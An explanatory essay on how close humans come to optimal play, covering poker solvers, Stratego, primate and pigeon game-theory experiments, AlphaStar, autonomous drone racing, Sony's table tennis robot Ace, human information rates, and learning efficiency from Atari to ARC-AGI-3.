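Suppose the matcher chooses heads 60% of the time, at random. The opponent's best reply is to choose tails every time, which wins 60% of the games and loses 40%. The opponent gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 coins per game on average, so the matcher's exploitability is 0.2. For a player who chooses heads with probability $p$, it is

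$$|2p - 1|$$

This is zero only when $p$ is 0.5. If both players choose heads half the time, neither can gain by changing alone, so this is the game's equilibrium.

A player's choices need to be unpredictable as well as right on average. A player who strictly alternates heads and tails chooses heads half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern wins every game. People find it hard to avoid patterns. In a university statement cited by Smithsonian Magazine, the poker professional Darren Elias said that players try to mix their actions randomly but most cannot do it consistently.

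### How regret minimisation works

Nobody can work out the equilibrium of a full poker game by hand. Most strong poker programs find an approximate one with counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays against itself and keeps a running total, called regret, for each action. After each game, it updates the regret $R(a)$ of action $a$:

$$R(a) \leftarrow R(a) + v(a) - \sum_b p(b)\,v(b)$$

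Here $v(a)$ is the result that action $a$ would have given, and $p(b)$ is the program's probability of choosing action $b$. The sum is the average result of the program's current strategy, so regret grows for actions that would have done better than average. In the next game, the program chooses each action with probability proportional to that action's regret, ignoring actions with negative regret.

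Rock-paper-scissors shows the first steps. The program starts at random, and a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

| Game | Program's strategy | Opponent plays | Results of rock, paper, scissors | Strategy's average | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One third each | Paper | −1, 0, 1 | 0 | −1, 0, 1 |
| 2 | Always scissors | Rock | 0, 1, −1 | −1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| 3 | Paper ⅔, scissors ⅓ | | | | |

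The program overreacts at first, but it plays against a copy of itself that adjusts in the same way. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of all the strategies the program has used approaches an equilibrium.

In poker, the program keeps separate regrets for every situation in which it has to act. It can calculate what its other actions would have earned because it has both sides' strategies. Keeping regrets by situation takes far less memory than comparing complete strategies. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards that has only 288 such situations but more than 10<sup>86</sup> complete strategies.

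### Cepheus and the hidden mistakes of good players

Bowling and colleagues applied a faster version of the method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which the bet sizes are fixed. The game has 3.19 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. The computation ran on a cluster of 200 computers for 68.5 days and used 900 years of processor-core time. The team announced the resulting program, Cepheus, in 2015.

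Poker researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. A perfect opponent would win 0.986 thousandths per hand from the poker program Cepheus, or about one cent if the big blind were ten dollars.

Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" because a human lifetime is too short to detect this weakness reliably. Someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would play about 61 million hands. The result of one hand typically varies by about five big blinds, so the lifetime average would still vary by

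$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{61{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.00064 \text{ big blinds}$$

An unlucky perfect opponent could therefore finish a lifetime of play behind Cepheus.

Visitors to the team's website played more than 3.5 million hands against Cepheus. Bowling and colleagues ranked the 821 visitors who had played at least 500 hands, using half of each player's hands for the ranking and the other half to measure losses, so that luck in the first half would not affect the results. The top fifth lost 87 thousandths of a big blind per hand and the bottom fifth lost 225. A player who folded every hand would lose about 750. These visitors were not necessarily experts, so their losses are weak evidence of how professionals would do.

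Older programs give a rough idea of how professionals would do:

| Program | Loss per hand to a perfect exploiter | Loss per hand to Cepheus |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris, 2008 | 235 | 22 |
| Hyperborean, 2009 | 441 | 19 |
| CFR-BR, 2012 | 37 | 9 |

Polaris narrowly beat a team of professionals in 2008. If the professionals were about as strong as Polaris, they would have lost only about 22 thousandths of a big blind per hand to Cepheus. But Polaris would have lost ten times as much to an opponent that knew its strategy and attacked its worst mistakes. The same may be true of the professionals, whose small losses to strong opponents could hide large errors, as in Tinsley's record in checkers. Nobody can check this directly, because nobody can write down the professionals' complete strategies.

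### Libratus and Pluribus

No-limit hold'em allows many bet sizes, which gives the two-player game about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points. This is far too many to solve the game the way Bowling and colleagues solved the limit version. In 2015, professionals beat the program Claudico by 0.091 big blinds per hand, according to *DeepStack*, a paper on a later poker program.

Brown and Sandholm's program Libratus first solved a simplified game that groups similar hands and bets together. During a match, it worked out a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand. Overnight, it calculated responses to bet sizes that its opponents often used but its strategy did not cover. In January 2017, it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals over 20 days and won by an average of 147 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand. If we treat the hands as independent,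 luck would produce a result like this in about 2 of 10,000 matches. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that Libratus used very large "overbets" that top players did not use at the time. Poker professionals had apparently overlooked a good strategy, as Go professionals had with early corner invasions.

Brown and Sandholm (2019) then built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em. Thirteen professionals took turns, five at a time, to play 10,000 hands against it. The researchers used a statistical method to remove some of the luck from each result. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 25. In another 10,000 hands, two professionals separately faced five copies of Pluribus and lost an average of 32 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 15. Pluribus was probably the better player in both tests, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

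Pluribus needed only two ordinary processors during play. Six copies took about 20 seconds to play a hand, roughly half as long as professionals take. If the computer used 400 watts, each hand took 8,000 joules. Six people taking turns to think, for 40 seconds in total, would use 800 joules at 20 watts per brain. Pluribus would then have used about ten times as much energy as the brains it beat, whereas Stockfish needed far less energy than a brain to play chess at champion level. Nobody tried to minimise Pluribus's energy use, so a more efficient program might use less than a brain.

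Training Pluribus to play better than professionals took 12,400 core-hours, which Brown and Sandholm priced at about 144 dollars. At 20 watts per core, that is about 890 million joules, roughly the same as the 720 million that a person's brain uses during 10,000 hours of practice to become an expert.

### Stratego and other large games

In two-player hold'em, an opponent can have only 1,326 different pairs of hidden cards. In Stratego, where each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag, there are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements. A multimillion-dollar industrial research project had failed to beat the best human players at Stratego.

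*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, one loss and four draws. At the 2025 world championship, it won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

Ataraxos learned through self-play and then trained a separate network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, it draws many likely arrangements of those pieces, plays out its options in each, and adjusts the probabilities of its moves. It took about 1.26 seconds per move against Niemeijer.

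Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, about one five-hundredth of the computing cost of the earlier project. It used 16 high-end graphics processors for a week and four for another four days. As with Stockfish, the computation used by an early program was a poor guide to how much strong play requires. But Ataraxos still needed 163 million games, which would take a person about 45,000 years at ten games a day.

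Programs have also beaten the best people at other games with hidden information. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, report such a result for Fog of War chess, a variant in which players cannot see most of the opponent's pieces. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play an online war game, using four graphics processors for seven days. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

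Poker programs have improved too. According to *PokerSkill* (2026), the current leader, GTO Wizard, beats the winner of the 2018 computer championship by about 0.194 big blinds per hand. The results show that the best people are weaker than the programs, but we don't know how far either side is from equilibrium, because these games are too large to calculate a player's exploitability exactly.

### Chimpanzees in a game of left and right

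An equilibrium can also be simple enough for an animal to reach through practice. In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had three mother-offspring pairs of chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute play versions of matching pennies on touch screens. Each player chose left or right. The matcher received pieces of apple if the two choices agreed, and the mismatcher received the apple if the choices differed.

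The researchers changed how much the matcher received for agreeing on each side. Suppose the matcher receives 4 for agreeing on the left and 1 for agreeing on the right, and the mismatcher chooses right with probability $q$. The matcher then earns $4(1-q)$ on average by choosing left and $q$ by choosing right. These are equal when $q$ is 0.8. If the mismatcher chose right less often than that, the matcher could gain by always choosing left. The mismatcher's rewards have not changed, so the matcher should still choose each side half the time, and only the mismatcher should behave differently.

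The chimpanzees did almost exactly this. The reward ratios below are the ones that give the predicted rates:

| Matcher's reward, left to right | Mismatcher should choose right | Chimpanzees chose right |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3:1 | 75% | 73% |
| 4:1 | 80% | 79% |

Sixteen Japanese students and 12 men from Bossou, a village in Guinea, played only the last version. The students used touch screens and the men used bottle caps. On average, their choice rates were 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium, compared with 2 for the chimpanzees. Higher stakes did not seem to help, since the men played for about a day's earnings and did no better than the students, who played for one-yen coins.

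The chimpanzees had more experience with such experiments, and each knew its opponent well. The researchers doubt that either fact explains the result, according to Caltech, where several of them worked. The students had used touch screens before, and the men in Bossou knew each other. The chimpanzees also played many more rounds, but they were still closer to equilibrium when Martin and colleagues compared only the first 400 rounds.

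Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that chimpanzees compete so often that they have evolved to be good at it, while human brains may have lost some of this ability as they developed language. Their evidence is that chimpanzees respond more strongly than humans to an opponent's recent choices, but that analysis excludes a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which a player almost always chose one side.

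Results from pigeons are a serious problem for this explanation. Hachiga, Schwartz and colleagues (2019) found in *Like chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), pigeons (Columba livia domestica) match and Nash equilibrate* that pigeons also reached equilibrium in these games. The birds followed the matching law, dividing their choices in proportion to the rewards each option had given them, as animals commonly do. Choices match rewards in this way when every option gives the same average reward per choice, which is also true at this equilibrium. A simulated learner that follows the matching law reached equilibrium too, so chimpanzees may not need any special skill at competition to do so.

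The experiment therefore only weakly supports the idea that selection has tuned brains for competition. Selection may instead have favoured a general way of learning from rewards that happens to work well in very small games. Choice rates also measure only part of the skill. *Pigeons (Columba livia) approach Nash equilibrium in experimental Matching Pennies competitions* points out that the best play requires making choices in an unpredictable sequence and detecting patterns in the opponent's choices.

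The people's distance from equilibrium also doesn't mean that they earned less. In the 4:1 game, if mismatching pays 1, the matcher earns 0.8 per round at equilibrium and the mismatcher 0.5. If the matcher always chose left and the mismatcher chose right two thirds of the time, they would earn 1.33 and 0.67. Both players can't do better than equilibrium in two-player poker, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

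### Playing the opponent instead of the equilibrium

Equilibrium play may also be the wrong goal in poker if the opponents are weak. In matching pennies, an equilibrium player breaks even against a matcher who chooses heads 60% of the time, while a player who always chooses tails wins an average of 0.2 coins per game. *Playing the Player* (2025) makes this argument for poker and describes Patrick, a program designed to exploit human mistakes. Patrick made a profit over 64,267 online hands against 7,159 people, though at stakes of only one and two cents. A professional who reads people well could win more money from weak opponents than a program that plays the equilibrium.

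But exploiting an opponent is risky. The player who always chooses tails would lose one coin per game if the matcher noticed and switched to tails. Choosing tails 60% of the time is safer, but it gains only 0.04 coins per game and risks losing 0.2. Either way, the possible loss is five times the possible gain. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) reports a program that exploits weak opponents and still plays robustly against equilibrium strategies, but only in two very small poker games.

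Brown and Sandholm also reply that equilibrium play does more than break even in a complex game, because opponents lose money whenever they make certain mistakes. Cepheus won 87 thousandths per hand from the top fifth of its visitors without adapting to any of them. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 thousandths per hand from a weaker player.

This defence is less convincing with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm describe a game in which several players each choose a point on a ring and want to be as far from the others as possible. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but there are infinitely many, so players who each calculate a different one may end up side by side. Brown and Sandholm therefore judged Pluribus by its results against people instead of its distance from equilibrium.

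To test whether people exploit weak players better than an equilibrium program does, researchers would need to have professionals and the program play the same weak opponents. People's ability to adapt has not been enough to beat strong programs. Niemeijer had three weeks to look for weaknesses in Ataraxos, knowing that it would not adapt to him, and won one of 20 games.

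## StarCraft, drone racing and table tennis: games of speed and movement

Chess and poker players can usually stop to think, but in fast games the situation changes while the player decides. If Moravec was right that evolution has refined perception and movement far more than reasoning, people should be closer to the optimum in these games than in board games.

Reaction time is the most obvious limit on a human player. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a table tennis ball often spends less than 0.25 seconds in flight between shots. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* puts an elite player's reaction time at about 0.23 seconds. A player who waited to see the ball leave the opponent's racket would sometimes have only about 0.02 seconds left to hit it, so players have to guess the shot from how the opponent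 prepares it and start moving earlier.

Having more options slows people down too. In 1952, the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time rises by about the same amount whenever the number of choices doubles. Movements are also imprecise, because nerves and muscles respond slightly differently each time, and faster movements miss by more. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes how Paul Fitts measured this trade-off in bits, where one bit is enough information to choose between two equally likely options. In Fitts's formula, the difficulty of moving a distance $D$ to a target of width $W$ is

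$$\log_2 \frac{2D}{W}$$

A target 2 centimetres wide and 16 centimetres away has a difficulty of 4 bits. Someone who reaches it in 0.4 seconds is working at 10 bits per second. At that rate, a target half as wide would take 0.1 seconds longer.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, argue that people act on only about ten bits per second in a wide range of activities, although their senses take in about a billion. They measure how unpredictable a person's actions are, counting only differences that matter to the task. If a player takes action $i$ with probability $p_i$, each action carries an average of

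$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

bits. With two equally likely actions, $H$ is 1 bit. If the player chooses one of them 90% of the time, it falls to 0.47.

One of their examples is the video game StarCraft, in which each player builds an economy and an army while fighting the other in real time. Professionals reach 1,000 actions per minute during intense battles. Many of these actions repeat the same few commands, so Zheng and Meister allow 1 bit for each, the same as for a letter of English text:

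$$\frac{1000}{60} \times 1 \approx 16.7 \text{ bits per second}$$

Their summary table lists StarCraft at 10 bits per second, but they expect such estimates to be right only to within a factor of about two.

The figure of 1 bit per action is a guess, and the result depends on it. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports about 10<sup>26</sup> possible choices at each step, or 86 bits if all were equally likely. Players never consider most of these, so the true figure is much lower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports that people point with a mouse at about 5 to 6 bits per second, so 16.7 bits per second seems roughly right for someone who also uses a keyboard.

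The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei accepted the estimate for conscious tasks but said that unconscious processes such as walking could have much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). His criticism matters for sports such as table tennis, where hitting the ball slightly harder changes where it lands. The estimate for typing ignores small differences in force because they don't change the text, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out.

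A table tennis player's information rate is much higher if we count the movement of the racket as well as where the ball lands. The opponent's half of the table has room for about 209 squares, each 10 centimetres wide. If a player can aim at any of them, each shot carries up to 7.7 bits, and players hit the ball about once a second. Moving the racket to the right place takes more information. Mukai and colleagues wanted their robot to do this to within 0.4 centimetres, in a space 3.6 metres long, 3.6 metres wide and 1.2 metres high. That takes up to 25 bits per shot, not counting the racket's angle and speed.

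Even an accurate rate would not measure how well people play. A chess player who chooses one of 30 moves every three minutes produces less than 0.03 bits per second, and so does Stockfish at the same pace. The low rate may, however, be a sign of waste. A single neuron can transmit about ten bits per second, as much as a whole person acts on. Zheng and Meister find no convincing reason why people can follow only one line of thought at a time, though a chess player who could examine many lines at once would have a powerful advantage. They also suggest that the brain may need billions of neurons to switch quickly between thousands of small tasks, in which case the waste would be smaller than it looks.

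### AlphaStar

In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar played StarCraft II under limits meant to resemble a person's. Some earlier programs had performed tens of thousands of actions per minute or viewed the whole map at once, which made it hard to compare their decisions with people's. AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, and had to move a camera to see most details, as people do. It took about 0.11 seconds to act on what it saw, and waited 0.37 seconds on average between looks at the game.

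AlphaStar first learned by imitating human play in 971,000 recorded games, which was enough to place it above 84% of ranked players. Copies of it then played each other for 44 days, and some trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar needed human games to become strong, because a program that experiments at random is very unlikely to find the thousands of actions a new strategy requires.

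The final version ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 active players on the European server and reached the top league with all three of the game's factions. It still couldn't beat the very best players, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*.

The fairness of the contest is harder to settle. In December 2018, an earlier version beat two professionals, Grzegorz Komincz and Dario Wünsch, 5–0 each. It had no limited camera view and could act more often, and Wünsch was not playing his usual faction. A prototype with a limited camera view then lost to Komincz. DeepMind consulted professionals about the limits for the ranked games, and Wünsch said playing the new version felt "very fair", though he also co-wrote the paper.

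AlphaStar kept some advantages. It could select its units anywhere on the map, and it received information that people have to remember or infer, such as an enemy's armour upgrades. A cap on the number of actions also does not make them less precise. However, its pauses between looks often made it slower than a person to notice something unexpected.

Vinyals and colleagues tested whether speed mattered by training versions of AlphaStar with different limits on how often it could act. Much lower limits made it considerably weaker, but higher limits also made it slightly weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small fights instead of learning a variety of strategies. AlphaStar's rank therefore probably came mostly from its decisions, with some help from precise control.

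AlphaStar's opponents did not know they were playing a program, so they had little chance to look for a blind spot like KataGo's. The result is seven years old, and StarCraft programs now could play at least as well. Training AlphaStar took 384 special-purpose chips running for 44 days, far more computation than the 2026 program for Generals.io, a simpler war game, needed.

### Drone racing

In drone racing, pilots steer a drone through a series of gates while wearing goggles that show the view from its camera. At the first competition for self-flying drones, in 2016, the top speed was 0.6 metres per second. By 2022, a drone called Swift could beat champion-level pilots on an indoor track, flying at up to about 22 metres per second. Its developers published the result in 2023. Swift carried a stereo camera and motion sensors, and its developers used an external motion-tracking system to train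 it.

An independent competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 banned such outside help. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning drone, which had a single camera, motion sensors and an onboard computer. Each race was two laps through 11 gates. The drone knocked out three human world champions in a row, with times of 17.18 seconds in the quarter-final and 16.59 in the semi-final. The fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14 seconds. The three champions have no recorded times in their heats against the drone, and the drone has none in the final, so we can only compare times from different heats.

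The drone won with very little computation. Its onboard computer, an NVIDIA Orin NX, is designed to run on roughly 10 to 25 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. The network that controlled the motors had only 192 artificial neurons in its hidden layers, though another network first had to find the gates in the camera images.

Some of the drone's advantage came from faster sensing and control rather than better decisions. It measured its own acceleration and rotation directly and updated its motor commands 500 times a second, while a human pilot has to see a change on the video before reacting. The drone's developers also trained it in simulation to find a fast route, and they could choose how much risk it took. Their faster networks tended to be less reliable, while the most cautious one succeeded in 88% of its 43 flights.

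People still win some races. *On Your Own* (2025) reports a contest with no external sensors in which the human pilot's best lap took 5.04 seconds and the autonomous drone's took 5.60. According to *(hu)Man vs. Machine* (2026), the best self-driving racing car was 10 seconds slower than the professional driver Daniil Kvyat in 2024, but lap times improved drastically the following season.

Drone racing only partly tests the evolutionary argument. Pilots rely on a visual system that evolved long ago, but steering a drone with two thumbs is as new to the human brain as playing chess.

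### Table tennis

Table tennis is a better test, because players use their own bodies to hit a moving object. Robots before Sony's Ace, including the one in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024), had not passed amateur level in competitive play, according to Sony AI. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* reports that in April 2025 Ace beat three of five elite players but neither of two professionals.

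Ace did much better a year later. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of its best-of-three matches against professionals between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5th (women) | 2 of 2 |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13th (women) | 3 of 3 |
| Shiomi | 32nd (women) | 5 of 6 |
| Nagao | 195th (women) | 3 of 3 |
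| Ryuzaki | 99th (men) | 1 of 3 |
| Okano | 179th (men) | 2 of 2 |
| Igarashi | 211th (men) | 1 of 2 |
| Ono | 296th (men) | 0 of 3 |

Ace beat Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medalist, in both of their matches (11–6, 11–3 and 11–3, 11–7). More than half of the 24 matches were internal tests without outside umpires. Mukai and colleagues report a slightly higher total, with wins over eight of nine professionals.

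Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. Ace won 13 of 14 matches against women, but the estimate for men looks generous, because Ace won only 4 of 10 matches against men, none of whom had ever ranked higher than 99th. In spring 2026, the best men were probably still better than Ace.

Ace's clearest advantage is in sensing. It tracks the ball with nine cameras and three more systems that measure its spin, and it responds in 0.02 seconds, less than a tenth of an elite player's reaction time. In top-level matches, players have an average of 0.66 seconds between the opponent's shot and their own. Reacting takes a person about a third of that time and takes Ace 3%.

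Ace and the professionals are more evenly matched in movement. Ace's racket can reach 22 metres per second, compared with about 20 in an elite player's smash. The professionals hit the ball about as fast as Ace did, and some of their shots had far more spin than Ace could produce.

Between 2025 and 2026, Sony's engineers gave Ace a larger network and more powerful motors. They also trained it on shots from stronger opponents and rewarded it for moving early to where it would hit the ball. The time it took to detect the ball fell only from about 10 to 8.5 milliseconds. Ace's sensing was already very fast when it failed to beat professionals in 2025, so better control and stronger motors probably explain most of its improvement. It might still lose to the same players if it had to react at human speed.

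People also found Ace hard to read. Hirano said it gets into position early and stops before hitting, which makes the shot's direction hard to predict. She normally looks for signs that an opponent is discouraged or nervous, and Ace showed none. All the professionals were facing it for the first time, so they may do better with practice. However, Shiomi lost both matches when she returned three weeks later.

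### What a contest with matched bodies would need

The simplest way to compare Ace's decisions with those of professionals would be to delay its camera signals by about 0.21 seconds, retrain it with that delay, and repeat the matches. If it still beat them, slow human reactions could not be the reason it won.

For a full comparison, the robot would have to see through two cameras on its head and use an arm no stronger or more precise than a person's. It would also have to balance on legs, whereas Ace's arm slides on a platform. Humanoid robots are still far from this. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning at 2nd World Humanoid* (2026) reports that the table tennis robots at an August 2026 competition used ten cameras around the table. In a tennis match at the same event, a humanoid traded shots with the Chinese star Zheng Jie but fell on its back when she made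 it move from side to side, according to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie in world's first* (2026).

These restrictions are appropriate if the question is whether people make the best use of their brains and bodies. If we instead allow any device that uses the same energy, fast cameras are a fair advantage. The racing drone's computer roughly meets that standard, but Ace probably uses far more energy than a person because it has to move an eight-jointed machine.

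### Whether people kept their lead for longer

People stayed ahead for longer in physical games. Programs overtook the best players at chess by about 2006 and at Go by 2017. Self-flying drones first beat champion-level pilots in 2022, and the robot Ace began consistently winning matches against ranked table tennis professionals only in 2026.

This order fits the evolutionary prediction, but StarCraft does not. Managing an imaginary economy is a very recent skill, yet the best StarCraft players were still ahead of AlphaStar two years after Go professionals had lost their lead.

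Engineering difficulties could also explain the delay. Mukai and colleagues found no commercial robot fast enough to compete with professionals, so they built one. Ace's developers also had to arrange matches against increasingly strong players to record how they play, while a Go program can play against itself. The drone's tiny control network suggests that some kinds of fast movement need little computation once the hardware is good enough.

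The tennis robot's fall is better evidence for the prediction, because balance is a much older skill than any racket sport and the robot was plainly worse at it than Zheng. But weak motors or too little training could also have caused the fall.

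## Unfamiliar games: how much experience people, programs and cultured neurons need

Most of the programs that beat champions in the earlier cases had practiced far more than the champions had. The best argument that humans are near the optimum may therefore be how quickly they learn, which is easiest to measure in a game the player has never seen.

### A limit on how fast anyone can learn

Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, compares improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. In a post that Towell quotes, he writes that eventually the ball is "already pretty damn spherical and any improvement is marginal". According to Towell, Chollet thinks that people are close to that point, and that they can get most of the advantages of machines' speed and memory from tools such as notebooks and computers.

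In his 2019 paper, Chollet gave this efficiency a mathematical form. Its core, for one task, is the ratio

$$\frac{GD}{P + E}$$

$GD$ is the difficulty of generalising, or how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already met. $P$ is the learner's relevant knowledge at the start, and $E$ is the experience it gains while practising. The full measure also accounts for the skill the learner reaches, and it averages over many tasks.

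Even a perfect learner needs some experience with an unfamiliar game. Suppose a new game has one of 1,024 equally likely sets of rules, and each test move has two possible outcomes. The best test move rules out half of the remaining sets, so no learner can identify the rules in fewer than ten moves on average. A person who needs 12 moves is 83% efficient. But if the learner knows from other games that only 16 of the sets are ever used, four moves are enough. Chollet includes prior knowledge in the ratio because it changes this limit.

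Towell's main objection uses the no-free-lunch theorem, which holds that all learners do equally well on average over all possible problems. People would then be near the optimum only for the kinds of problems their ancestors faced. Chollet had used the same theorem in a 2017 essay arguing that no intelligence is truly general and that machines would not improve themselves explosively.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, replied to that essay the same year, arguing that the theorem has little bearing on the real world because it gives equal weight to problems with no pattern. If a key has moved a block left nine times in a row, then across all conceivable rules the tenth press is as likely to move it right as left, so experience is useless. But in any game a person would design, the key probably moves the block left again. Yudkowsky added that human brains work far better than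 other primates' brains even in places where they did not evolve, including the Moon. His reply also weakens Towell's argument, since a learner could be better than people at every kind of problem that actually occurs.

Towell's better objection, about memory, is that someone with 500 facts in a notebook can still think about only a handful of them at once, so a pattern that involves all 500 may stay hidden. Chess players have the same difficulty with long variations. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, accepts that learning new skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it fully defines intelligence.

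Some of the evidence for Chollet's view is now out of date. Towell cites the visual puzzles that Chollet published with his 2019 paper, on which people scored about 85% and AI systems scored much lower. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on those puzzles and 95.8% on a harder second set.

### Atari games in 38 days or two hours

In 2015, DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned 49 Atari video games from the screen and the score. It had about 38 days of playing time on each game. DeepMind compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours. With over 450 times as much practice, DQN reached at least 75% of the tester's score on 29 of the games. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving blocks of ice to build an igloo, its score was less than a tenth of the tester's.

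However, the tester already knew a great deal. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues changed the pictures in a simple platform game so that ladders and dangerous objects no longer looked like what they were. The rules stayed the same, but people took much longer to finish. People seem to learn new games quickly partly because of what they already know.

Pedro Tsividis and colleagues gave a program similar knowledge in 2021. It starts with the assumptions that a game contains several types of object, that each type moves in its own way, and that something happens when two types touch. It searches for the set of rules that best explains the game so far. If those rules don't yet cover what happens when the player touches a blue square, it moves the player to touch one. It uses its current rules to plan a way to win. On 90 Atari-style games, it learned about as fast as people did, usually within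 minutes.

This shows that learning as fast as people do doesn't require anything unique to brains, but the agent also had a large head start. It received a list of objects instead of raw pixels, and it wrote its theories in the same kind of language that the researchers used to write the games. In the example with 1,024 sets of rules, this would be like knowing in advance which 16 to consider.

Programs without such a head start soon improved too. EfficientZero, published in 2021, learned each of 26 Atari games from about two hours of play. Its median score was 109% of the human reference score, and it reached a similar overall level to DQN with 500 times less data. It learns to predict the results of its actions and searches through predicted outcomes before it moves, so it does a great deal of computation for each second of real play.

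EfficientZero and the human tester had roughly the same amount of practice, and the program started with no knowledge of objects or ladders. This is strong evidence against the idea that only brains can learn a game in hours. However, researchers had spent years improving their methods on the same Atari games, and some of what they learned went into the program's design, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than it looks.

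### Neurons in a dish

Cultured neurons let researchers study biological learning without most of a person's prior knowledge. In 2022, Brett Kagan of the Australian company Cortical Labs and his colleagues reported that a layer of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play a simple version of Pong, in which a paddle must hit a moving ball.

The neurons grew on a chip covered in electrodes. The chip signalled the ball's position by stimulating some of the neurons, and the activity of others moved the paddle up or down. The neurons received a short, predictable signal after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. The researchers expected neurons to change their activity in ways that make their input more predictable, which in this game means hitting the ball. Rallies grew longer within about five minutes of play in cultures that received this feedback, while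 cultures that received no feedback did not improve.

The improvement was small, and the cultures still missed often. Many neuroscientists objected to the paper's description of the cultures as "sentient". Fuat Balcı and colleagues argued in a 2023 reply that the experiment didn't support this word or the claim of intelligence. Their criticism doesn't affect the change in rally length, but it is a good reason to describe the result simply as a change in behaviour after feedback.

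In 2025, Moein Khajehnejad, Kagan and colleagues compared the cultures with three standard deep reinforcement learning methods, which learn by trial and error as DQN does. They limited each program to about as much play as a culture gets in one session. The cultures improved more than the programs, even when the researchers gave the programs simpler information than a full picture of the screen.

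The comparison is fair for those three methods, but they are weak baselines. They usually train on millions of examples and start from random settings, so they have barely begun to learn after a few dozen rallies. Programs built to learn from little data, such as EfficientZero, would have been a better test. Cortical Labs also sells computers that contain living neurons, so it has an interest in the outcome.

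Pong is so easy that almost any suitable prior knowledge is enough to win. A player who knows that the paddle should follow the ball needs only one try to find out which signal moves the paddle up. The cultured neurons learn very slowly by comparison. In 2024, Vincent Strong and colleagues reported that a cell-free gel that conducts electricity became up to 10% more accurate at a similar version of Pong. Charged particles in the gel drifted in response to earlier signals and so acted as a simple memory. A modest improvement at Pong is therefore weak evidence that neurons learn near the optimum.

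The cultures do better on energy. If each neuron uses an equal share of a brain's 20 watts, 800,000 of them use about 0.2 milliwatts. The chip and the equipment that keeps the cells alive use far more.

### Games with hidden rules

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, provides the most direct comparison so far between people and programs at learning new games. Players see a 64 by 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. They have up to five keys and an undo command, and in some games they can click on a cell. No instructions explain what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, because the designers wanted players to need only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and gravity.

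Nothing on the board changes until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Later levels combine rules the player discovered in earlier ones. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, says the designers rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries. ARC Prize made 25 of the games public, uses 55 to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

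The score measures action efficiency, or how few moves a player needs to complete a game it has never seen. To set the human baseline, ARC Prize invited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each. For each level, ARC Prize ranks everyone who finished by the number of actions they took and uses the middle player's count, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of finishers is even. If the baseline is $h$ actions and the program takes $a$, its score for the level is

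$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose five people finish a level in 14, 17, 20, 26 and 45 actions. The baseline is then 20. A program that takes 25 actions scores (20/25)², or 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. ARC Prize stops a program at five times the baseline, here 100 actions, when it would score only 4%. Squaring the ratio therefore lowers the scores of players who try everything until something works.

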